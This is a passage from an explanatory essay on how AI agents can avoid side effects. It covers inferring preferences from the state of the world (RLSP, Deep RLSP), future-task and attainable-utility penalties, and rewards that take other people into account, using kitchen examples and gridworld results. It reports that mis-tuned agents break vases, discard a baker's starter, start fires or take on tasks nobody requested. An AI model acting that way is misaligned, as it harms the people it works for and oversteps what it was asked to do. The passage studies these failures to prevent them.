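One assumption is that the robot knows the dynamics, meaning how the environment behaves and what each action does to it. Although the unbroken jar on the high shelf was uninformative, finding the starter inside it alive may be evidence that the baker cares about it. Suppose the starter dies unless somebody feeds it every week. A baker who didn't care might happen to feed it in a given week with probability 0.1, and a baker who cared would do so with probability 0.95. If it is alive after four weeks, the evidence favours caring by about 8,000 to 1. But a robot that believed starter could survive without food would see no evidence of care. Conversely,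 a robot that didn't know dust settles by itself might conclude from a dusty vase that somebody had made it dusty on purpose.

The robot also needs to know what people could have done. Jeon and colleagues interpret the observed state as one the person chose, perhaps without thinking about it, from all the states they could have brought about. Nobody tells the robot what these options were, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. For example, if the baker had glued the vase to the counter, its survival through ten walks would be much weaker evidence that the baker took care on each one.

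The method also assumes that a designer has written the relevant features by hand. The robot can learn from the live starter only if one of the features is whether it is alive. Letting the algorithm invent features while it learns the reward doesn't solve this because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, a single state contains too little information to identify the relevant ones, and the algorithm might settle on a reward of 1 for exactly the observed state and 0 for everything else. An omelette and a kitchen fire would then both get a reward of 0. Their version of RLSP learns the features separately, from other data about the environment.

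Finally, the designer has to specify how long people have been acting. In the ten-walks example, each walk that the vase survives multiplies the evidence by 1.98, so the ratio is about 2 to 1 after one walk and 926 to 1 after ten. If the designer assumed 20 walks when there had been ten, the robot would calculate a ratio of about 860,000 to 1. It would still correctly conclude that the baker cared, but with far too much confidence.

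RLSP also assumes that people had finished what they were doing when the robot arrived. If the baker has stopped making bread to answer the door, the robot may infer that the baker wanted flour all over the counter. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that makes neither assumption about time. It considers pasts of any length and treats the observation as equally likely to have come at any point between a person's start and their goal. In one test, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the method infers from the blocks on the table which word they intended and which blocks they had touched. Its answers in this and other tests correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people. However, it works by comparing a list of possible goals, such as words, and would need to be extended before a robot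 could use it to learn what the person was trying not to break along the way.

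## What that inference recovered in tests and what it missed

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small gridworlds. In each, a person called Alice has been acting for some time when the robot arrives. The robot receives a task reward that usually leaves out something Alice cares about. RLSP infers Alice's weights from the state she left behind, and the robot plans for the sum of the two rewards. The researchers scored its behaviour against Alice's full preferences, which the robot never saw.

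The tests compared RLSP with a robot that followed the task reward alone and with robots that had either a deviation penalty or a reachability penalty. The deviation penalty grows as the features move away from their values when the robot arrived. The reachability penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies when the robot makes states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

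| Grid | Task reward alone | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
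| Distant vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Each method needs a number that sets how much the task counts relative to everything else. The researchers tuned this number for every method, so the comparison is fair, but a household robot would have no known correct behaviour to tune it against. When Lindner and colleagues reran these grids in 2021, they raised the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they had the task rewards that led to bad behaviour and knew that some change was needed.

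### The vase, the train and the apples

In the first grid, Alice has crossed a room without walking into the vase. RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walks around the vase on its way to the purple door. Both penalties have the same effect, so RLSP does no better than simpler methods on this grid. It also gives a small positive weight to standing on carpet, which Alice had no preference for, because the usual routes to the top door cross a carpet.

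The second grid adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. With the deviation penalty, the robot immediately breaks the train to stop its position from changing. This is a drastic case of interference, in which an agent stops changes it did not cause. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted, but it gives broken trains a negative weight.

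In the apple grid, the task reward is always zero. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot keeps picking them. The two penalties give a robot no reason to pick any apples.

### One battery gone

Only the battery grid tests whether RLSP can infer that an effect is allowed. Shah and colleagues took the train grid and added two batteries, which nobody replaces once they are used. Without a new battery, the train stops after ten steps. By the time the robot arrives, Alice has used one battery and the train is running.

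In the easy version, the task reward covers both reaching the purple door and keeping the train running, so a robot can use the second battery without inferring anything. The penalties interfere because they treat picking up a battery as a side effect. In the hard version, the task reward mentions only the door. A robot that follows it lets the train stop, and neither penalty helps. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, so its robot picks up the battery, goes to the door, and leaves only to put the battery in the train.

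This is the right behaviour, but RLSP also gives batteries the mistaken negative weight mentioned earlier. A simplified version of the gradient, covering only the moment when the robot arrives, shows why. We assume that a simulated Alice with weights of zero uses a battery in one run out of five, and that in the other four the train has stopped.

| Feature | State the robot found | Simulated average | Difference |
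|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries left | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Train running | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |

RLSP lowers the battery weight and raises the train weight by the same amount. Using a battery changes both features, so the state provides no evidence for adjusting only one weight.

The prior makes this worse. Suppose Alice's behaviour makes sense only if using a battery is worth 2 to her. Weights of 2 on a running train and 0 on batteries would explain it, and so would weights of 1 and −1. A bell-curve prior centred on zero penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second. RLSP therefore favours the second pair, in which Alice dislikes batteries, although "may be used" would correspond to a weight of zero on batteries.

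Other evidence could distinguish the two explanations. If Alice disliked batteries and had enough time, she would have used up the second one too. If the room had a bin, she could have thrown both away, and the battery still lying there would suggest that she didn't mind it. But a battery in this grid can only be put in the train, so mistakenly inferring that she disliked batteries did no harm and did not affect the score.

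The grid also covers only half of the omelette problem. Shah and colleagues removed the vases and made the train unbreakable, so the robot never had to use up one thing while sparing another beside it. RLSP's separate weights should let the robot do this, but none of the five grids tested it.

The result does show that simulating the past is useful. Lindner and colleagues ran a simpler method, AverageFeatures, on the same grid. It ignores the past and weights each feature in proportion to its value in the observed state. One battery was left, so the method gave batteries a positive weight, which counts against using them up. It also broke the vase in the first grid, because the feature counted broken vases and there were none, so its weight was zero. Lindner and colleagues thought the method would probably have worked if the feature had counted unbroken vases.

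### The vase Alice never passed

In the last grid, the vase is directly on the robot's route but far from any sensible route Alice could take to her goal. RLSP is given her starting point, in the bottom left corner. As Shah and Krasheninnikov explain, she could have broken the vase only by taking a very long detour, and pasts with such a detour contribute little to the probability of the observed state. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walks through the vase.

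This tests an off-list effect, since the inference contains almost nothing about the vase. With either penalty, the agent leaves the vase intact because the penalty doesn't depend on what Alice did. RLSP in effect allows the agent to break the vase because evidence about it is missing.

Shah and colleagues then repeated the tests without giving RLSP the starting state, treating every state as an equally likely start. In some possible pasts, Alice begins at the purple door, and her shortest way to the goal goes through the vase. The intact vase is then evidence that she would have walked around it, so the robot walks around it too.

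An intact vase can be very weak evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose the vase is on her shortest route from a tenth of the possible starting points, and that on such a route she breaks it with probability 0.5 if she doesn't care and 0.01 if she does. The vase then survives one walk with probability 0.95 if she doesn't care and 0.999 if she does, so survival is only about 1.05 times as likely if she cares. If the vase were certain to be on her route, the ratio would be 1.98. Still, inferring even a slightly negative weight on breaking the vase can be enough to make the agent avoid it, if the detour is short and the task isn't weighted too heavily.

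The robot behaves better when it doesn't know the starting point. Shah and colleagues call this counterintuitive and explain that when the starting point is known, RLSP overfits to the few pasts consistent with it. The spurious preference for carpets in the first grid also disappeared when the starting point was unknown. But the robot would go back to breaking the vase if it later learned that Alice always starts from the same corner.

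It also doesn't protect everything. The jar of starter on a high shelf is out of the way wherever the baker starts, so its survival is still no evidence that the baker cares about it. A vase that arrived an hour ago tells us little either, because nobody has had much chance to break it. Uncertainty about the start also weakened some correct inferences. In the first grid, the weight on broken vases moved closer to zero because Alice had no opportunity to break one in many of the added pasts.

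Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need not be especially careful about the assumed starting point, but warned that this might be true only in their gridworlds. The warning seems important, because that assumption determined whether the distant vase broke.

### When the assumed past is too short or too long

Shah and colleagues also varied RLSP's assumption about how many steps Alice had acted, but kept the observed state the same. When the number was too small, the robot did worse because one or two actions could serve many different goals, which left RLSP's estimate of what Alice wanted uncertain.

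When the assumed number of steps was too large, RLSP still learned what to avoid, but it did worse at inferring positive preferences. Two apples picked in ten steps suggest that Alice wants apples, but two in 100 steps suggest that she hardly cares, since she could have picked many more.

Results were even worse in the battery grid. The train's state shows that Alice put its battery in two steps before the robot arrived. If she had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to do so, and hardly any set of preferences explains that. So inferring the exemption, unlike inferring the prohibition on breaking vases, depends on knowing roughly how long Alice had been there.

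Shah and colleagues describe the decline as graceful because, in the worst cases, the robot did about as well as with the task reward alone. They conclude that RLSP does not hurt. That comparison is fair, but the task reward alone makes the robot go through the vase. Chandra and colleagues, however, called RLSP "highly sensitive" to this setting.

Shah and colleagues also thought RLSP might infer bad rewards if the assumed past covered only part of a long-term plan, but they did not know how serious this problem would be.

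### Unrequested tasks and things nobody arranged

In the apple and battery grids, the robot scores a success when it does something nobody asked for. In the hard battery case, it leaves the door it was sent to because it has inferred a second job. Alice wanted this second job done, so the scores don't reflect the doubts Shah and colleagues had about inferring tasks.

Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls the preference that makes the inferred reward conflict with new tasks "status quo bias". The dissertation treats the inferred reward as a starting belief about what the person wants, which the robot updates as it interacts with them. The baker could then correct a mistake about batteries or eggs, but only if the baker is around.

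RLSP also can't detect preferences for things that people did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People want the air to contain it, but it is there in spite of human activity, so RLSP, which infers preferences from signs of human effort, can't detect that preference. They considered this a minor concern for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

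### Simulating the past backwards

Lindner and colleagues extended RLSP beyond small grids with Deep RLSP, which uses neural networks to sample a few hundred plausible pasts.

The method works backwards from the observed state. One network, the inverse policy, predicts the last action the person took, and another, the inverse dynamics model, predicts the state in which they took it. Repeating these two predictions produces a past of any length. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the earliest state in that past, with a simulated person who acts on the current reward weights. It subtracts the forward feature totals from the backward ones and uses the difference to update the weights.

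A third network learns the features, so nobody has to write them by hand. It trains on recordings of the simulated robot, mostly making random movements, and learns to convert each state into 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. RLSP then weighs these numbers as its features.

The backward networks no longer use where the person started, so the assumed length of the past matters less. However, the algorithm could in principle settle on a past in which nothing happened, because that would explain the present state perfectly. Lindner and colleagues did not see this in their experiments. Small errors in the backward guesses accumulate, and pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results than pasts of ten. If one step is one movement of a robot's joints, ten steps would be too short to cover a walk across a kitchen or a week of feeding a starter.

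### Results on simulated robots

The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Lindner and colleagues first trained a simulated robot on the true reward for a task, such as running. They then gave Deep RLSP between 1 and 50 states sampled from that robot's behaviour, but not the reward, and measured how well a robot trained on the inferred reward did the task. Each state included the speeds of the joints as well as their positions, which made the reward a little easier to infer.

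| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP, one state | Deep RLSP, ten states | AverageFeatures, ten states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 3 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,829 |
| Hopper moving forwards | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 3,103 |

The cheetah is a simple running robot, and the hopper has one leg. Each score is an average of only three runs, and some vary a lot between runs. The pendulum's score of 303 has a standard error of 299, which suggests one run did well and two failed. The hopper scores come from a version that penalizes falling. In the usual version, a fall ends the run, and Deep RLSP scored at most 72 out of 3,274.

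Deep RLSP reached about a third of the full score for running forwards, which is impressive from a single state. But AverageFeatures, which doesn't simulate the past, did much better at running backwards, because a snapshot of a running robot already contains most of what there is to learn about running.

The simulated past mattered more for unusual skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match a jumping skill fairly well. AverageFeatures produced nothing resembling either skill. The researchers judged these results by watching videos, because no reward function existed for these skills.

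They also found that training a robot harder on the inferred rewards for these skills made it perform them worse. The jumping became very erratic, and the balancing robot tended to fall or flip forwards. If the same happened with an inferred reward for not damaging a kitchen, a better planner might do more damage than a mediocre one.

None of the MuJoCo tasks involved side effects. The "human" and the "robot" were the same simulated body, as Lindner and Shah note, so the robot could copy the inferred behaviour and never had to combine somebody else's preferences with its own task. Lindner and Shah consider the method promising for learning constraints such as not breaking the vase.

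The only side-effect tests of Deep RLSP were reruns of the five gridworlds, where it behaved the same way as the original algorithm. The researchers supplied the features for these tests by hand instead of having the algorithm learn them, because a door in such a grid is just a particular square, and training a network to reconstruct states doesn't encourage it to represent that square separately. Deep RLSP again learned nothing significant about the distant vase. Lindner and colleagues treat this as the correct result because the state contains hardly any evidence about the vase. That is reasonable for an inference algorithm, but a robot would still have to decide whether to walk through the vase.

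### Work since Deep RLSP

Nobody appears to have published a direct successor to RLSP in 2025 or 2026 that tests side effects. The closest earlier method, from Chandra and colleagues in 2023, also traces possible pasts backwards from one observed state, but none of its tests concerned side effects. It needs about ten samples per possible goal, while an earlier method needed over 300,000 on a 7 × 7 grid.

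Research on household robots has continued to infer preferences from how people leave things, but mainly to decide where objects belong, and a misplaced object is easy to move back. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements from 72 people, who put away household objects in settings such as pantries and fridges. Methods that used both a person's earlier arrangements and the current state of the shelves did better than methods that used only one. Real people were also less consistent than the rule-following users in earlier datasets, so a method that assumes one fixed set of weights may fit them poorly.

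*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds a decision about when not to place an object. The system consults a language model when its own model of the user is uncertain. RLSP lacks such a step, which would be useful for the distant vase, although this system applies it to tidying. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) uses richer evidence than a single state. Its agent uses several demonstrations of a person's habits to interpret a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple".

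Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, test something closer to the problem of side effects. They gave 16 language models 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements, including privacy limits and catastrophic risks, that a model could discover by exploring its environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the tasks. These models don't reconstruct the past as RLSP does, but their training may already have covered what sourdough starter is, which would help with a jar that nobody has ever come close to breaking.

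## Rewarding the ability to complete possible future tasks

A robot that infers preferences from the state of a kitchen learns nothing about a vase that nobody has come near. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a reward that doesn't depend on evidence of what people have done. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same kitchen, which nobody resets between tasks. If the robot breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still complete other tasks. The designer has to define possible tasks, which seems easier than defining damage.

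### Averaging over tasks that nobody has set yet

The robot doesn't know its next task, so the reward averages over many possible ones. In a state s, it is

future task reward = β × D(s) × the sum, over all possible tasks i, of F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Each possible task is to reach one goal state, which gives a reward of 1, while every other state gives 0. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to get from s to goal i if it acted optimally. With γ at 0.99, Vᵢ(s) is about 0.90 when the goal is ten steps away and 0 when the agent can no longer reach it.

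F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Krakovna and colleagues treated every possible state as equally likely to be the goal, so F(i) is 1 divided by the number of states. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ at each step before that, as if the task had a small chance of ending at every step. The weight β sets how much future tasks count compared with the current one.

Real tasks are more complicated than reaching a single state, but many break down into such goals. For example, an agent that spares each of two vases can also do a task that needs both. The reversibility reward is a special case of the formula in which the only possible future task is to return to the starting state.

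With many possible future tasks, the reward can distinguish small losses from large ones. For example, a kitchen robot might have 100 equally likely future goals, each worth 0.9 if the robot can still reach it. Breaking the eggs rules out two of them, perhaps a cake and a soufflé. Breaking the eggs and the vase rules out seven, and a fire rules out 90. With β at 1, the rewards at the end of the task are as follows.

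| What the robot has done | Goals still reachable | Future task reward | Reversibility reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken the eggs | 98 | 0.882 | 0 |
| Broken the eggs and the vase | 93 | 0.837 | 0 |
| Set the kitchen on fire | 10 | 0.09 | 0 |

The reward gives the robot a reason not to break the vase after it has broken the eggs, and a much stronger reason not to start a fire. Nobody had to list these effects or observe how people treat vases. The reward would also encourage the robot to stop other people from eating the eggs, but a second version of the method removes this incentive.

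### Choosing the weight

Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β that still lets the agent complete its current task. In their experiments they tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000.

The three ways of making an omelette compared earlier earned task rewards of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83, with the most destructive earning the most. For simplicity, we add the future task reward only once, at the end. A robot that does nothing can still reach all 100 goals, so it earns a future task reward of 0.9β.

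| Plan | Total with β at 0.3 | Total with β at 30 | Total with β at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.270 | 27.00 | 90.00 |
| Cook and go around the vase | 1.065 | 27.26 | 89.00 |
| Cook and smash the vase | 1.071 | 25.93 | 84.52 |
| Cook, smash the vase and start a fire | 0.857 | 3.53 | 9.83 |

With β at 0.3, the robot smashes the vase because the shortcut is worth slightly more than the five goals it loses. With β at 100, it does not cook. The rule selects β = 30 from the eight values, and the robot then makes the omelette without breaking the vase. Any β between about 0.44 and 44 would produce this behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to set it very precisely.

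With this rule, the designer also doesn't have to guess what shortcuts the robot might find. But someone has to try the task at several values of β to see where the robot stops doing it. That is easy in a simulation but harder in a kitchen, where β may need to change with every new task. A β of 30 suits this omelette but would stop the robot from doing a less valuable task that used up the same eggs.

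### Permission to do whatever the task requires

One reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues worried about "analysis paralysis". The agent would never use eggs for breakfast because it might need them for a cake later, and the same would apply to anything in limited supply. The researchers agreed that this would happen if β, the weight given to future tasks, were high, and answered that β has to be low enough for the agent to succeed at the current task.

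This answer deals with the paralysis shown in the last column of the table. The robot's permission to break eggs comes from the value of β, not from an explicit instruction. Someone has lowered β until the robot makes the omelette, so the robot may cause any loss that making the omelette requires.

The baker might have refused some of those losses. Suppose the only frying pan is stuck behind the jar of sourdough starter, and the robot can't reach it without tipping the starter into the sink. Losing the starter rules out three more goals, so cooking now rules out five in total, a loss of 0.045β. Since the omelette is worth 0.80, the robot cooks only if β is below about 18. The rule therefore selects 10 instead of 30, and the robot pours away the starter, even though the baker would probably have preferred to keep it and eat toast.

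In the extreme case, the robot can cook only by burning down the kitchen. With β = 1, the fire plan earns 0.83 + 0.09 = 0.92 and doing nothing earns 0.90, so the rule selects β = 1 and the robot starts the fire. In the first case, Zhang and colleagues' method would treat the starter as a locked or unknown feature and would stop or ask. A designer could add a similar safeguard here by setting a minimum β and having the robot report any task it won't do at that weight, but someone would then have to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

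The reward measures how much an effect rules out, regardless of whether anyone wanted the effect. Schimpf and Fluri make this criticism of future tasks and two related methods in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*. Their main concern is the opposite mistake, in which nobody wrote a drastic action into the task reward, so the agent avoids it even though people would have welcomed it. They also point out that an agent has to learn the values of future tasks by exploring, so it has no protection against side effects when it first acts in a new place.

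### Tests with vases, boxes and coins

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in small gridworlds, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal. In Vase, the shortest path goes through a vase and a slightly longer one goes around it.

In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. If it takes the quickest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can never retrieve it. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. But the agent will then be on the other side of the box, so even this route makes the exact starting state unreachable.

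Soko-coin, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, comes closest to the omelette problem. The agent has to collect two or three coins, which disappear permanently when collected. Boxes stand in the way, and pushing them against walls is faster than going around them but leaves them stuck. The agent therefore has to make some irreversible changes while avoiding others, a combination that neither the whitelist experiment nor the battery grid tested.

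The table gives the average number of side effects per episode after training.

| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 coins | Soko-coin, 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward worked only in Vase, the one grid where the agent could complete the task and still return to the start. The exact future task reward prevented every side effect in the three grids where the researchers could calculate it.

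Calculating the future-task reward exactly requires the distance from every state to every goal, which took too much memory with three boxes and three coins. The learned version uses a small neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the value of that task. With three coins, this reduced side effects from 3 to 1.04 per episode, which still means about one stuck box each time. The learned version also used a looser rule for β, accepting the highest value at which the agent earned at least 90% of the full task reward.

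An average of 0.12 broken vases could mean that every trained agent sometimes broke the vase, or that a few always did. The second seems more likely. The researchers trained 50 agents and reported an uncertainty of 0.05, about what one would expect if six agents broke the vase every time and 44 never did. The uncertainty of 0.06 for Box fits the same pattern, with 11 of 50 agents causing the side effect every time. A robot like one of those six would break every vase in its way, so it would be important to test each trained robot separately.

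### Which future tasks count

The uniform distribution is convenient because nobody has to decide which tasks matter, but it gives the same protection to things of very different value. Suppose the robot's description of the kitchen records whether the starter is alive and whether a particular speck of dust is on the windowsill. Killing the starter rules out the half of all states in which it is alive, and blowing the speck out of the window rules out the half in which the speck is on the sill, so the robot would try equally hard to avoid both.

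Counting complete states also protects the vase less when a task uses up many things. If the kitchen contains only three eggs and a vase, each whole or broken, it has 16 possible states. Breaking the vase first would rule out eight of them. After the robot breaks all three eggs, only two states are still reachable, and breaking the vase rules out just one.

We can work out when this becomes a problem for the omelette if we ignore distances and give each reachable state a value of 1. With four eggs, the highest usable β is about 0.85, and the penalty for breaking the vase after the eggs is about 0.027. This exceeds the 0.02 gained by taking the shortcut, so the robot goes around. With five eggs, the penalty falls to about 0.013, so the robot breaks the vase. This is a milder form of the flaw in the reversibility reward, since damage that the task requires reduces the penalty for further damage.

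The result depends on how the robot describes the kitchen. If it records only the number of whole eggs left, five eggs and a vase have 12 possible states instead of 64. Breaking the vase after all five eggs then lowers the future-task reward by about 0.08, so the robot leaves it intact. The earlier example with 100 goals avoided the problem because it treated goals as separate tasks, such as baking a cake, that don't specify the condition of everything else in the room.

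Another reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues thought a list of tasks might leave things out. Protecting every statue in a museum would require a task for each one, whereas a reversibility reward covers unforeseen damage more easily. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that the uniform distribution includes the starting state as a goal, so it penalizes everything that a reversibility reward penalizes. The objection is stronger against a shorter list of realistic tasks.

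Krakovna and colleagues do not specify the distribution but suggest learning it from human feedback. Separate research on household robots already uses realistic tasks, although its purpose is to save time. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot chooses the plan that minimizes the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of one follow-up task, drawn from those it is likely to receive. Such a robot would ignore the speck of dust, because no task involves it, but would protect the starter if people often asked it to bake bread.

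However, a realistic distribution loses much of the uniform one's appeal, because an effect that nobody foresaw is likely to matter for a task that nobody foresaw either. If only the baker makes the bread, none of the robot's tasks involve the starter, so the robot has no reason to keep it. A designer could mix the two distributions, giving most of the weight to likely tasks and a little to everything else. This would give the starter some protection, but no more than it gives the dust.

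Both distributions also depend on what the robot can perceive. If its description of the kitchen is the same whether the starter is alive or dead, killing the starter doesn't make any goal unreachable.

### One random goal in a larger world

Attainable utility preservation, the method to which Turner turned after whitelists, suggests that the choice of tasks may matter less than it seems. The agent has a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be arbitrary, and pays a penalty when an action changes how much of them it could collect:

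reward = task reward − λ × the average, over all auxiliary rewards i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i the agent could expect to collect if it took action a now and pursued that reward from then on. The second term is the same quantity if the agent instead did nothing for one step. The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, unlike in the future task method. As with β, the designer's choice of λ determines how much change the agent may cause to complete its task.

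In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated levels based on the Game of Life, with billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Patterns of green cells are easy to destroy and don't affect the task reward, so they correspond to the vase. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

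The agent used only one auxiliary reward, which nobody designed. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares this agent with one that used a standard learning method and had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with the standard agent | Task reward compared with the standard agent |
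|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells, new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a method that contains no information about green cells. Turner and colleagues also tuned the settings on only the first task and reused them on the others, which is a harder test than choosing a new weight for each agent. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the levels used for training. In a further test on the first task, with a new level every time, their agent still caused fewer side effects than the standard one.

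Their explanation is that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of many rewards at once, so protecting almost any one of them protects the rest. If so, a robot might preserve the starter while protecting some unrelated ability. But on that explanation, more auxiliary rewards should help, or at least do no harm, and the agent did worse with four or eight than with one. This surprised the researchers, who had no firm explanation for it. A random reward also has no particular connection to what people care about, and a jar on a shelf may affect fewer of the robot's abilities than a pattern of cells affects in SafeLife.

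Penalizing every changed cell protected green cells better in two of the tasks, but earned less reward. In the task with random yellow cells, the agent with this penalty usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation can fail in a similar way if its penalty weight, λ, is too high. At five times the usual λ, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents and, because the original method has no principled way to choose the weight, adjusts it after each observed success or failure.

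### Whose future tasks count

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future task rewards and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself could still do. This matters in a kitchen because the people who use it can do things that the robot can't, and vice versa.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, replace the robot's own future tasks with those of whoever comes next. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward of

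γ × α₂ × the sum, over all V, of P(V) × V(s)

V(s) is the total reward that another person could expect from state s, and P(V) is the probability that V describes what this person wants and can do. The researchers call α₂ a "caring coefficient". If γ is 1 and every V describes one of the robot's own possible tasks, the formula becomes the basic future task reward.

They compared the two in a simulated kitchen that several cooks use in turn. In one test, the robot's cooking leaves traces of peanut. The robot could cook there again after a quick clean, which takes one step, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. In another test, a tall robot has to put the salt back on a shelf for a shorter cook.

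| Test | No extra reward | Robot's own future tasks | Next cook's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: close the fridge | next cook can't cook | next cook unaffected | next cook unaffected |
| Peanut: clean or disinfect | next cook can't cook | next cook can't cook | next cook unaffected |
| Salt: choose a shelf | next cook can't cook | next cook needs one more step | next cook unaffected |
| Cookies: preheat the oven | next cook unaffected | next cook saves two steps | next cook saves two steps |

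When the reward covered only the robot's own future tasks, the robot still closed the fridge, because spoiled ingredients would be a problem for any cook. In the peanut test, it spent one step on cleaning and left the kitchen unusable for the next cook. The method treated contamination as acceptable because the robot itself had no allergy. When the reward included the next cook's tasks, the robot spent a second step on cleaning.

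These tests show why it matters whose abilities the robot counts, but not that a robot could find out what other people want, since the programmers gave it that information. Alamdari and colleagues say that they did not address how to obtain a realistic distribution and that the robot may fail to avoid side effects if the distribution is wrong. For example, a robot that didn't know about the allergy would clean the kitchen and leave.

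Other people's tasks can also limit how much of something the robot may use. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a student kitchen, which shouldn't finish the milk if others may need some later. The same reasoning would let a robot use three eggs for an omelette and leave the other nine for a cake, a limit that a whitelist entry for breaking eggs can't set.

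The 2024 paper also shows how the caring coefficient changes what a robot does. Three agents want to reach an exit, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The shortest path goes through Alice's garden, and Alice loses 20 whenever someone walks on the flowers. A robot with a coefficient of 0 for Alice walks through the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 goes around. At a coefficient of 10, the robot accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence, because Bob is coming later and would otherwise trample the flowers, which the robot now counts as a loss of 200. It now prevents damage by Bob as well as avoiding its own, although its task did not include building a fence.

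Preheating the oven is a similar case of unrequested help. Designers can discourage it by having the robot compare the final state with the starting state and giving it no credit for making anyone better off. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the best plan might still do some harm and just enough good to cancel it out. The paper also describes a worst-case reward, which uses only the V with the lowest value. A robot with that reward would be very safe, but it would disinfect the kitchen if there were any chance that the next cook had an allergy, so it would probably spend a lot of time disinfecting.

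Giving more weight to others doesn't always improve the overall result. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a workshop with one key. A robot that gave no weight to others left without returning the key, so the next agent couldn't work. A small weight, or "caring coefficient", fixed this with almost no loss of reward. With a much larger coefficient, the robot carried extra materials to the factory for the next agent, and the average reward of the two fell.

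People may also lose an ability because they don't know what the robot has done. *Epistemic Side Effects* (McIlraith, 2023) gives the examples of changing someone's password and moving objects to an unknown place. A robot that puts the starter in a different cupboard can easily bring it back, so the move hardly affects the robot's own future tasks. But the baker may look for the jar, assume it is gone and start a new culture. The robot has to consider what the baker knows, as well as what the baker could physically do, to count this as a loss.

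### Robots that share a kitchen and people who share a world

Recent work combines realistic tasks with concern for others. In *Courteous Anticipation*, Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026) simulate robots that receive tasks one at a time in a home or a restaurant. In the restaurant, only the cook can safely use the stove, and only the cleaner can wash dishes. If the cleaner clears a table by leaving a dirty bowl on the nearest counter, the cook loses the counter space and has to call the cleaner back to get a clean bowl.

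Each robot therefore considers several plans for its current task and picks the one that minimizes the plan's own cost plus the expected cost of every robot's next task. A separate neural network estimates each robot's future cost, so adding a robot requires training one new network but not retraining the others.

| Setting | Cost saved compared with ignoring the future | Cost saved compared with considering only one's own tasks |
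|---|---|---|
| Home, two robots | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Restaurant, three robots | 20.5% | 6.7% |

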